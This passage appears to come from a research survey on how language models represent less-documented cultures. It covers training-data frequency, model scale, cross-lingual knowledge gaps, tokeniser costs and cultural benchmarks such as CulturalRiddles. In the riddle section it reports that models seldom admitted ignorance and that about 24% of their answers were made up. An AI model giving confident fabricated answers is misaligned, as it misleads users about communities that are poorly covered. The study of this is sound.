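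The symbols that the model borrowed from one culture to describe another mostly came from well-documented cultures. For example, it sometimes described a South Korean neighbour as wearing a kimono. The more documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often the model gave its symbols to other cultures (the correlation was 0.716 for food and 0.763 for clothing). The model also gave more borrowed dishes to cultures with fewer documents about their food (a rank correlation of −0.521). Li and colleagues suggest that borrowing happens when two cultures appear together in documents on the same subject. For kimonos, the documents mentioning both Japan and South Korea were largely about fashion, art and weddings.

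Generic answers are often true. A neighbour from Trinidad probably eats chicken, and most people there own jeans. The prompt called for something likely, so the test measured which items the model ranks as most probable. OLMo might still have recognised a Trinidadian dish if asked about it by name. The procedure for choosing words also discarded some unlikely ones, although changing its settings left more than 90% of the symbols the same. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what a model produces when no particular item is named than about everything it has stored.

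### Whether larger models shrink the long tail

OLMo-7B is small and dates from 2024, and larger models know many more rare facts. Huang and colleagues explain why with a simplified model that can hold a fixed number of features. Training keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and usefulness for prediction. A larger model keeps everything the smaller one does, plus features that rank lower. It also forgets less between mentions of a rare fact, because once it predicts the common material well, that material changes the weights only slightly. In their experiments with OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion weights, only the larger ones learned the rare tasks.

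Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated how size and frequency combine in real models. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the works existed, whether the details were correct and whether they were relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula to a score between 0 and 1:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

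P is the model's size in billions of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two factors explain about 60% of the variation. According to the formula, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as having more than a thousand times as many works on the topic. This comparison is uncertain because larger models usually train on more text as well, and S is only a proxy for what was in the training data.

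DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, has 1.6 trillion weights. Across the 24 topics Smith and colleagues tested, its scores had almost no correlation with the number of works on each topic, so the disadvantage of topics with few works had largely disappeared within the range they tested. At the extremes, it scored 0.90 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the second topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still 20 times DeepSeek's size.

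Scores also dropped steeply in a test that used rarer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as the year an institution was founded or the field of a little-known computer scientist. Each tenfold increase in model size raised scores by about 16 percentage points overall, but by 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the rarest, where even the best models scored about 22% to 28%. The test's design produces part of this pattern, because Li based the tiers on which of six models of increasing size could answer each question.

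The same study compared open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no measurable improvement over time among models of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models are quickly catching up with older, larger ones. A model can't work out a founding year or many customs by reasoning, so it has to store them. A model made smaller and cheaper may therefore lose some knowledge of less documented cultures even when its reasoning scores hold up.

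Larger models learn more of the rare facts in their training data, but some facts are always too rare to be learned. In practice, how well a model covers a community depends on which of the community's facts appear often enough for that model to learn. The largest current models may learn about a festival from a few hundred documents, but a model small enough to run on a phone may not. No model, whatever its size, can learn a custom that its training data doesn't describe.

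### What document counts miss

This kind of tracing requires a public corpus, which rules out the strongest commercial models. The experiments that directly changed frequency used invented facts and artificial tasks. The evidence about real cultures is correlational, and a culture with many documents may also differ from others in ways that make it easier to learn, such as having many dishes with unique names.

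The counts are also too low. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that an exact search of a corpus misses a sentence reprinted with different punctuation. The searchable index for OLMo-2, a later version of the model, also doesn't include the text used in the last stage of pretraining. For cultural items, varied spellings probably cause larger errors.

A document count doesn't measure quality or viewpoint either. A tourist's complaint about the food in Laos counts as much as a Laotian cook's recipe. Dolma is almost entirely in English, so much of its text about Laos probably comes from travellers, restaurant reviewers and emigrants. The search may also favour outsiders, because it requires the name of the country or nationality, which a visitor is more likely to mention than a Laotian cook writing for other Laotians.

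## How the language of a question limits the cultural knowledge a model can use

A language model may get a cultural question wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact in one language and cannot retrieve it in another. Developers can add a missing fact only with text that contains it. If the problem is retrieval, improving the model's skill in the language of the question may be enough.

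### How to tell missing knowledge from inaccessible knowledge

Researchers can ask a model the same cultural questions in the local language and in English. A lower score in the local language may only mean that the model reads that language badly. To control for this, researchers also ask questions that require no cultural knowledge, such as school physics, in both languages.

These scores are invented:

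| | English | Local language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-neutral questions | 85% | 65% | −20 points |
| Cultural questions | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

The model scores 20 points lower on neutral questions when they are asked in the local language instead of English, but only 5 points lower on cultural questions. Something about the local language offsets 15 points of the drop on cultural questions, but the model's weak skill in that language hides this benefit and makes English look like the better choice.

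A percentage point of accuracy is harder to gain near the top of the scale than in the middle, so researchers often compare log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. In log-odds, the difference is −1.12 for neutral questions and −0.20 for cultural ones, so the local-language benefit is about 0.9.

Average scores don't show which facts a model is missing, so researchers have to compare its answers in the two languages question by question. Suppose the model answered 30% of the cultural questions correctly in both languages, 20% only in English and 15% only in the local language. Ignoring lucky guesses, it has learned 65% of the facts but can use more than half of those in only one language. It may not have learned the other 35%.

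Even failing in both languages doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the model. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that trying a question across several languages improved recall in every model tested. Repeating a question can also help. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one question correctly in Hindi but often got it wrong in Hebrew. If its Hebrew answers scatter around the right one, the model is probably just less certain in Hebrew. If it keeps making the same error, the knowledge is more likely not transferring to Hebrew.

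### Facts that models know in some languages only

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in seven languages on facts about nine countries. Its benchmark, XNationQA, covers 1,760 wars, leaders, monuments and national parks. A typical question asks which part of China a national park is in. Each fact has four wordings in each of the seven languages, for a total of 49,280 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

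The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all nine countries for GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

| Model and topic | English | Spanish | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, monuments | 96.1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4, national parks | 97.3 | 94.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 |
| Mixtral, monuments | 93.3 | 88.5 | 20.5 | 37.2 |
| Mixtral, national parks | 91.0 | 84.3 | 19.9 | 24.8 |

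Models often answered questions about a country better in English than in the country's own language. Tanwar and colleagues also took the facts a model knew in at least one language and calculated what share it knew in all seven. GPT-4's share was 63% for monuments but only 28% for leaders' birth years, and Mixtral's was between 1% and 9%, depending on the topic. So when these models got a fact wrong in one language, they often knew it in another.

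Some of the low scores have a different cause. Llama-2-7B scored 3.8% on monuments in Hindi, where random guessing would score 25%, so it was probably failing to give a usable answer. This can happen in English too. Qwen3-8B scored 12% on leaders in English and 48% in Spanish. In extra tests of three newer models, English was the best language in only three of 12 combinations of model and topic, and answer-format problems may partly explain this.

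Being better in a language did not mean that GPT-4 knew more about the country where it is spoken. Averaged over the four topics and all seven languages, it scored about 82% on China, 78% on India, 73% on Spain and 71% on Germany, although it generally scored lower in Chinese and Hindi than in Spanish and German. The ranking of countries is rough, because each country has its own questions and some sets may be easier. Tanwar and colleagues also took their lists from English Wikipedia, which favours facts that English speakers have written about. The benchmark has no African or South American countries, for which there may be much less English material.

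### Whether weak language skill hides a local benefit

XNationQA has no culture-neutral questions, so it can't separate language skill from access to knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) includes such questions as a control in a study of 79 models and 13 languages. Each language had 2,058 neutral questions and 73 to 1,000 cultural ones, mostly from regional benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English, and native speakers removed bad translations.

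They estimated each model's ability with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

The S-shaped curve σ turns the difference into a probability. A question has the same difficulty in both languages, while a model has a separate ability for each language and type of question. Three gaps follow:

- Language-skill gap = local ability − English ability, on neutral questions
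- Raw cultural gap = local ability − English ability, on cultural questions
- Knowledge gap = raw cultural gap − language-skill gap

The language-skill gap averaged −0.79. A gap of that size lowers a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% in English to 31% in the local language. No combination of model and language had a positive language-skill gap, even for French and Chinese. The knowledge gap, however, favoured the local language in 98% of combinations.

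| Resource level | Languages | Language-skill gap | Raw cultural gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Zhang and colleagues cite the Joshi classes as the source of these levels, but their numbers for Japanese, Hindi and Korean are one lower than in the original. Across the 13 languages, the levels correlate strongly with language skill (0.84) but not clearly with the knowledge gap (−0.30). A model's origin mattered more to the knowledge gap. On Chinese questions, the gap averaged 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for the others.

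The benefit is clearest in models with good language skills. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and the two other commercial models had a positive raw cultural gap in most languages, so their users would usually get better answers by asking in the local language. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also did better on cultural questions in those languages than in English.

Translation may account for part of the knowledge gap. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local languages, while the cultural questions were translated from the local languages into English. A question is probably easiest in its original language. This would lower local-language scores on neutral questions and English scores on cultural ones, and both effects would make the knowledge gap look larger. Neutral questions originally written in the local languages would be a better control.

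Zhang and colleagues conclude that models perform worse in a local language largely because of limited skill in that language, rather than missing knowledge. Their design supports this explanation for the gap between the two languages, but it can't show how much a model doesn't know in either. They also excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions. Even their lowest resource level includes Telugu and Nepali, which have far more text than Chichewa.

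Missing knowledge may matter more for less documented cultures. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal representations of three small open models as they answered cultural questions. The models were less prone to replace low-resource cultures with dominant ones. Yu and colleagues suggest this is probably because the models had stored little about those cultures, but this is an inference, since the study did not check the training data.

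### How the language changes advice

The language of a question also affects the answer when the question mentions no culture. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education. Five small or medium-sized models answered each request ten times in six languages, and another model scored the answers out of five.

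Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Jain and Chopra describe this as a low-resource problem, although Hindi is in Joshi class 4. To check whether the judge was simply biased towards English, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally in English still scored higher.

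They then translated all the answers into English and had the judge assign each to one of six cultures. The judge usually chose the culture associated with the answer's original language, such as Indian culture for Hindi. It had no category for culturally neutral answers, so the test probably exaggerates the pattern. Still, a Hindi speaker in Canada could get advice that assumes they live in India.

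Language also affected factual answers. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 questions about 29 regions from CulturalBench, a test of cultural facts, and gave them to Qwen3-14B. The model's accuracy varied much more between languages than between versions of the questions with different random strings added, so sensitivity to small changes in a prompt doesn't fully explain the variation.

### Reading comprehension without cultural knowledge

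A model has to understand a question before it can answer it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension with 40 short yes-or-no items in 12 languages. In one item, John deceived Mary, Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Three models and 480 native speakers answered the items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for half the languages.

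| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

As a question language, English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, although English has far more text. Catalan may benefit from its similarity to Spanish, since all three models did better in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish.

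Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the low Japanese and Greek scores reflect script and limited data, but limited data is a poor explanation for Japanese, which is in the top Joshi class. The items also test one narrow skill, working out who did what to whom, and the models may handle this construction unusually badly in Japanese. English was ahead in every case on Zhang and colleagues' neutral questions, which cover a much wider range. Still, the comprehension results show that more data in a language doesn't guarantee better understanding of it.

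*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on longer passages, asking the same questions about equivalent passages in different languages. All five did worse in some languages. The most common problem was an incomplete answer. Better cultural knowledge would not fix this, because the passages contained the answers.

### Why some languages need more tokens

Part of the disadvantage comes from the tokeniser, which has a fixed vocabulary of letter sequences that were common in the text used to build it. Common English words usually become one token each, while words in less common languages become several. In a script that the vocabulary barely covers, a single character can take more than one token.

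Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens in about 2,000 sentences translated into African languages. These are the results for GPT-5's tokeniser:

| | English | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.22 | 2.26 | 8.97 |
| Tokens in 1,000 words | 1,220 | 2,260 | 8,970 |
| Words that fit in 128,000 tokens | 105,000 | 57,000 | 14,000 |
| Yearly cost of a chat service | $183,000 | $339,000 | $1,345,000 |

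The last row assumes a million questions a month, with 1,000 words in each question and each answer. Companies charge by the token, so an Amharic service costs over seven times as much as an English one. Its answers also take longer to generate. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so an Amharic speaker can include much less background about a local custom or law than an English speaker can (third row).

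These figures assume that a text has the same number of words in every language. Amharic often uses one word where English uses several, so the real difference is probably smaller. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the total number of tokens in the same programming lessons in each language. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, which GPT-5 also uses, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, so a context window of 128,000 tokens held only as much Bengali content as 82,000 tokens would hold in English. Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English, even though it is written in Latin letters.

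Languages that need more tokens per word don't necessarily get less accurate answers. Somide compared tokens per word with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.039). Amharic needed by far the most tokens per word, yet GPT-4o scored 59.3% in it, compared with 37.0% in Wolof, which needed relatively few. Somide attributes the differences in accuracy mainly to the amount of training data, but did not measure it.

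Developers can reduce the number of extra tokens by using a larger vocabulary that covers more scripts. Amharic takes 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokeniser, but only 2.47 times as many with the tokeniser of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) proposes adding tokens to an already trained model for characters that currently take several. In tests on 12 languages with a small Llama model, text encoded in fewer tokens often produced internal states similar to those produced by the original encoding.

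### Why facts stay in one language

Tokenisers can also keep knowledge apart. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of languages and added 2,048 invented facts to the text. One was about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared up to 1,000 times in each language, and the researchers fitted this formula to the results:

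accuracy in A = constant + β_A × mentions in A + β_B × mentions in B

The ratio β_B ÷ β_A measures how much a mention in language B helps the model answer in language A, compared with a mention in A. For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9% across both directions in a model with 360 million weights, so about 110 mentions in one language helped as much as one mention in the other. In a model with 7 billion weights, the average was 5.9%.

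To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except for their separate sets of tokens. The model still shared practically nothing between the copies, which differences in grammar or culture can't explain. When the researchers made each pair of matching tokens share half of their internal representation, the figure rose to 82.7%.

Real languages are harder to connect. Replacing Arabic words with the tokens of their English translations raised sharing to 12.6%, while spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not help at all. Sharing requires tokens with shared meanings, which a common alphabet doesn't provide. A Malawian journalist's English article about a wedding may therefore do little to help a model answer a question about weddings asked in Chichewa.

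The models in this experiment were small and learned only two languages, so the percentages may not apply to the largest models. But *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also reports little transfer with real facts. The researchers removed every mention of certain entities, such as people and places, from a model's Persian training text and then asked about them in Persian. The model scored 39.9% on their measure of transfer from English, meaning that most of what it had learned in English was unavailable in Persian. This score is not comparable with Gaber and colleagues' figures.

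Names seem to be a particular obstacle. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), accuracy was 13% lower when a question was in a different script from the language the fact came from. Much cultural knowledge is about named dishes, festivals and places, and the tokens for those names change completely from one script to another. Teaching the models to consider how a name might be spelled in the other script significantly reduced the gap, so many of these facts were already stored in the models.

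### Languages competing for capacity

A model that stores the same fact separately for each language also uses capacity that could hold other facts. Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at the languages it already handled, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tests models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered scores in the original four on all five benchmarks, even though the amount of training per language stayed the same. Tokenisers cannot be the cause, because these models do not use them. A larger model regained the lost scores and did better than the model trained on only the original four languages.

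The size of the penalty varies widely between studies. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that a model that standardises informal spelling fell about 40% from its peak when it covered 12 languages, even though each added language increased the total data. *ATLAS* (2025), which fits a formula to many multilingual training runs, finds only a mild penalty, partly offset by what languages learn from each other. It also finds that enlarging the model helps more than adding data.

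Languages may not have to compete for a model's capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to represent meanings consistently across languages grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 10 languages to 100 would roughly double it. But the proof covers how a model arranges meanings, not how many facts it can store. If a model stores a separate copy of each fact for every language, storage grows in proportion to the number of languages.

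The burden is also greater for some languages than for others. If training keeps what is most frequent and useful for prediction, as Huang and colleagues' model suggests, rare facts in small languages should be the first to be lost. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of models that use only some of their weights for each token, finds that good average quality does not guarantee good quality in every language. A developer who checks only the average could add 20 languages and not notice that Amharic had got worse.

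## What tests of cultural knowledge show across resource levels

On CultureAtlas, ChatGPT scored only 1.5 points lower for low-resource countries than for high-resource ones. Most other tests, including tests of models from 2026, show gaps of tens of points. Some of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Researchers ask questions in different languages, and a model can guess the right answers in some formats but not others, so the size of a gap is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers measured it.

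### Everyday questions in 16 countries and regions

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on knowledge of everyday life, with questions such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions suggested the questions. The researchers dropped any that made sense in only one place and kept 500. Five people from each place answered each question, and a model's short answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. The table gives average scores across the models for six places, with questions in the local language.

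| Place | Language | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.2% |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.1% |
| Iran | Persian | 50.8% |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.9% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.2% |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.2% |

Models' weaker skills in low-resource languages explain part of the gap. Models answered questions about Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and West Java better in English than in the local language, but they answered questions about Spain and China better in the local language.

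The two Koreas make a cleaner comparison because they share a language. GPT-4, the best model in the test, scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Of the wrong answers about North Korea that reviewers checked, 18% used words found only in South Korea. But the reference answers for North Korea are less certain than the others because Myung and colleagues could find few people who had lived there.

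Scoring by matching words is also imperfect. The researchers reduced words to a basic form before comparing them, but acknowledge that some correct answers were still counted as wrong. This probably happens more in a language like Amharic, where a word can take many forms, so the 12.2% score may understate what the models knew about Ethiopia.

*From Facts to Folklore* (Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in Bengali on 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia and accepted an answer only if it contained the exact term. The models got between 27% and 38% right, and did better on terms whose pages had more visitors. When they were asked the same questions along with the Wikipedia text that contained the answer, they got between 66% and 86% right.

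Models given the text no longer had to know the fact, so their remaining errors must have other causes, such as misreading, a different spelling or a badly written question. GPT-4o scored 38% without the text and 78% with it. If those other causes spoiled the same share of otherwise correct answers both times, it knew about 49% of the facts. This rough estimate suggests that missing knowledge was the larger problem, but that the raw score exaggerated it.

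### What multiple choice hides

Multiple choice avoids the spelling problem but rewards guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among n options for the rest, its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ n

Suppose a model knows 90% of the facts about one country and 30% about another. The format alone can halve the gap:

| Format | First country | Second country | Gap |
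|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer, no lucky guesses | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Four options, random guesses | 92.5% | 47.5% | 45 points |
| Four options, guesses right 40.4% of the time | 94.0% | 58.3% | 36 points |
| Two options, random guesses | 95% | 65% | 30 points |

The 40.4% in the third row is the score of a simple program that Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran on *CulturalBench*, a set of 1,696 questions in English about 45 countries and regions. The program ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name, as chopsticks are with China. Random guessing would get 25%.

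Chiu and colleagues then turned each question into four statements and had models label each one true or false, giving credit only when all four labels were correct. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, scored 61.4%, down from 89.6% on multiple choice. The stricter marking could explain much of that drop. A model that labelled 88.5% of single statements correctly, with errors occurring at random, would get all four right about 61% of the time (0.885⁴).

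On the true-or-false version, regional averages ranged from 57.9% for North America to 37.8% for the Middle East and West Asia. South Asia scored 51.5%, ten points above Eastern Europe, so the ranking doesn't follow economic development. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models may benefit because developers hire many Indian annotators. The range of scores is much narrower than BLEnD's, probably in part because the writers revised their questions to make them harder for a model. This would remove easy questions about the United States as well as Egypt.

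The question format seems to affect the size of the gaps between countries more than the countries' order. Myung and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version of BLEnD, and countries' scores on it correlated at 0.98 with their scores on the short-answer version in English.

*Global PIQA* (2025), to which more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed, has two parts. The first has 100 everyday questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of them are specific to a culture. Each question has two answer options, so guessing alone scores 50% on average. The second has 103 practical questions with little cultural content, translated into 131 varieties, with four options each.

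On the translated part, the best proprietary model had a gap of 68% between its best and worst languages, so it scored 32% or less in its worst, close to the 25% that guessing would give. The best open model averaged over 25% lower in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa than in those of Europe or East Asia. Because these questions avoid local customs, the gaps mostly reflect how well models understand the languages rather than how well they know the cultures.

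### Riddles from 62 communities

CulturalRiddles, a test by Nguyen and colleagues, does not give answer options. Over six months, 167 native speakers wrote its 6,191 riddles in their own languages, for communities in 45 countries. The riddles cover eight shared topics, such as politics, sports and everyday life, and two more topics chosen by each community. The Japanese writers, for example, chose public bath etiquette. A second native speaker checked that each riddle had clear clues and a correct answer.

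Riddles require a model to use what it knows. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar ability with questions that combine cultural knowledge and several steps of reasoning. It covers 14 languages and 51 communities, and only some of its questions are open-ended.

One German riddle is "Name of the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 is 9 November. The Kaiser's abdication in 1918, the Nazi pogrom of 1938 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 all happened on that date, and Germans call it the *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". To solve the riddle, a model has to read the date the German way and then give the nickname. Native speakers scored some of the models' answers as follows:

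| Answer, in English | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Germans' day of fate | Correct | A longer form of the expected answer |
| 9 November | Incorrect | The date, not its name |
| 11 September 2001 | Incorrect | The American reading of the date |
| The Reichstag fire | Incorrect | An unrelated event |
| I don't know | Admits not knowing | |

The model that answered "9 November" had identified the date but got no more credit than one that named the Reichstag fire. There is plenty of German text about this date, so the models probably failed more because they misinterpreted the clue than because they lacked data.

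The researchers tested 28 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as web search. Each configuration answered 6,090 riddles, for a total of 170,520 answers. Simple rules scored exact matches and blank answers. Native speakers scored 59% of all answers, and two language models scored most of the rest, with their score counting only when they agreed. Accuracy is the share of answers that were fully correct.

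Exact matching alone would have missed about 47% of the correct answers, including "Germans' day of fate". Human scoring also tended to raise weaker models' scores by a larger proportion, so exact matching would have exaggerated the differences between models.

The language models used as judges agreed with native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with each other. But each rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. They were also lenient with the strongest models, and together accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected.

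### Accuracy by resource level

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.4% across the 57 communities that had usable human scores. GPT-5.5 followed with 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 66.0%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 63.8%. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and those with 8 billion weights or fewer scored 10.4% or less.

Newer models may do better. Nguyen and colleagues also turned the riddles into crosswords, and GPT-6 Astra placed 88.3% of the answers correctly. But crosswords reveal the length of each answer and some of its letters, and this version left out several languages, so the two scores are not comparable.

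With all configurations pooled, accuracy fell at each step down the page-count tiers:

| Resource level of the language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| High | 37.0% |
| Medium | 30.8% |
| Low | 18.0% |
| Extremely low | 12.7% |

These averages include many small models that failed almost everywhere, which makes the differences look smaller. The effect was stronger in a statistical analysis that accounted for each model's ability and for features of the riddles. The odds of a correct answer were about 10 times higher for high-resource languages than for low-resource ones, although the confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 50 times. The difference between high- and medium-resource languages could be due to chance.

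The eight hardest communities were speakers of Swahili in Kenya, Afaan Oromo in Ethiopia, Luganda and Lumasaba in Uganda, Yoruba in Nigeria, Sudanese Arabic, and Buginese and Mongondow in Indonesia. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 43% on them. No model got more than 22% in Lumasaba or Mongondow.

Swahili is in the medium tier, and Sudanese Arabic is in the high tier with Arabic. Within each tier, the standard deviation of accuracy across communities was 8 to 13 points, more than the 6-point difference between the high and medium averages. Accuracy differed by 5 to 26 points between communities that share both a language and a script. Models averaged 46.3% on riddles from Chinese speakers in Singapore and 28.5% on riddles from mainland China in simplified characters, although far more Chinese text comes from the mainland.

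The mainland riddles were probably just harder. Most communities had only one or two writers (Lumasaba, Luganda, Buginese and Mongondow each had one), and some writers tested their riddles on AI tools to adjust the difficulty. The benchmark also has no general human score, so a 22% ceiling is hard to interpret without knowing whether most Lumasaba speakers could solve these riddles or only the writer's neighbours could. The verification rules out riddles that nobody else can solve, but it doesn't measure how many people can solve the rest.

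Nguyen and colleagues estimated that individual riddles accounted for about 60% of the variation in difficulty, language for 24%, communities within a language for 13%, and topic for 2%. The number of pages in each language can explain at most the 24% that comes from language. The amount of text about each community and the frequency of each answer could explain some of the rest. Riddles whose answer included a very rare word had about half the odds of a correct response. The answer to one of these riddles was *bebinca*, a layered pudding that people in Goa eat at Christmas. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 instead answered *kuswar*, the platter of sweets that includes it.

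### How much English translation recovers

To see how much of the difficulty came from language, the researchers gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities. They excluded 41 translations that gave away the answer, such as "I am the art of making pottery", where the answer was "pottery". Accuracy on the rest rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models scored about 69% on riddles from high-resource communities, so translation closed about a fifth of the gap:

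(32.4 − 22.1) ÷ (69 − 22.1) = 0.22

The gain was 14 to 18 points for Buginese, Lumasaba and Yoruba, and about 6 for Mongondow. Sudanese Arabic showed no clear gain. Models already read Arabic fairly well, so their trouble with the Sudanese riddles more likely comes from a lack of knowledge about Sudan.

The estimate of one fifth is rough. Translation can destroy a pun or remove a hint, which could make a riddle harder in English even for a model with the right knowledge. The researchers also scored the English answers without native speakers, and the comparison used different riddles for the high-resource languages. Still, these errors would have to be very large for language to account for most of the gap. For these five communities, unlike the better-resourced languages in Zhang and colleagues' study, the problem goes beyond weak language skill, because the models do badly in English too.

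### Regional models, web search and admitting ignorance

Developers sometimes adapt a model to a region. Qwen-SEA-LION, a version of Alibaba's Qwen for Southeast Asia, scored 5.5 points higher on the riddles than the ordinary version, but it did not gain significantly more in Southeast Asia than elsewhere. The regional versions of Tiny Aya, a family of small models from Cohere, did not differ significantly in any region. The Tiny Aya result is weak evidence against regional training, because the models answered so few riddles correctly that a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

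Earlier tests had mixed results on whether models do better on their developers' home region. In BLEnD, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B had the highest score on China, and HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on North Korea. In CulturalBench, GPT-4o scored 64.6% on East Asia, ahead of the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 (61.3%) and Qwen2.5-72B (58.8%). BLEnD's questions were in Chinese and Korean, while CulturalBench's were in English, so the home advantage in BLEnD may come partly from the models' better Chinese and Korean.

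Web search lowered GPT-5.5's score on riddles by 11.8 points. The writers had designed the riddles so that a single search would not solve them, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that search results may reinforce the most familiar association. One Kenyan riddle asks for the "home of the Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the railway itself. Web search may not lower scores on plain factual questions, because a search is more likely to find the answer.

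The prompt instructed models to answer "I don't know" if they did not know, but they did so in only 0.80% of the answers scored by rules or native speakers, and no model did so in more than 3.81%. About 24% of the answers were made up or unrelated to the riddle. Someone asking about a poorly documented community is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than someone asking about the United States, and will rarely get a warning.

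### Widely documented facts and local ones

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) sorted individual questions, rather than languages or countries, by how well English sources document the answer. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school exams, professional tests and licence tests in 86 countries. The original *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covered 44 languages.

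The new version separates neutral questions, such as mathematics, from questions about a region. Some regional facts, such as major historical events, are widely documented, while others, such as those about folk practices or traditional instruments, appear mainly in local sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models tested.

| Model | Neutral, original language | Neutral, English | Widely documented, original language | Local, original language | Local, English |
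|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

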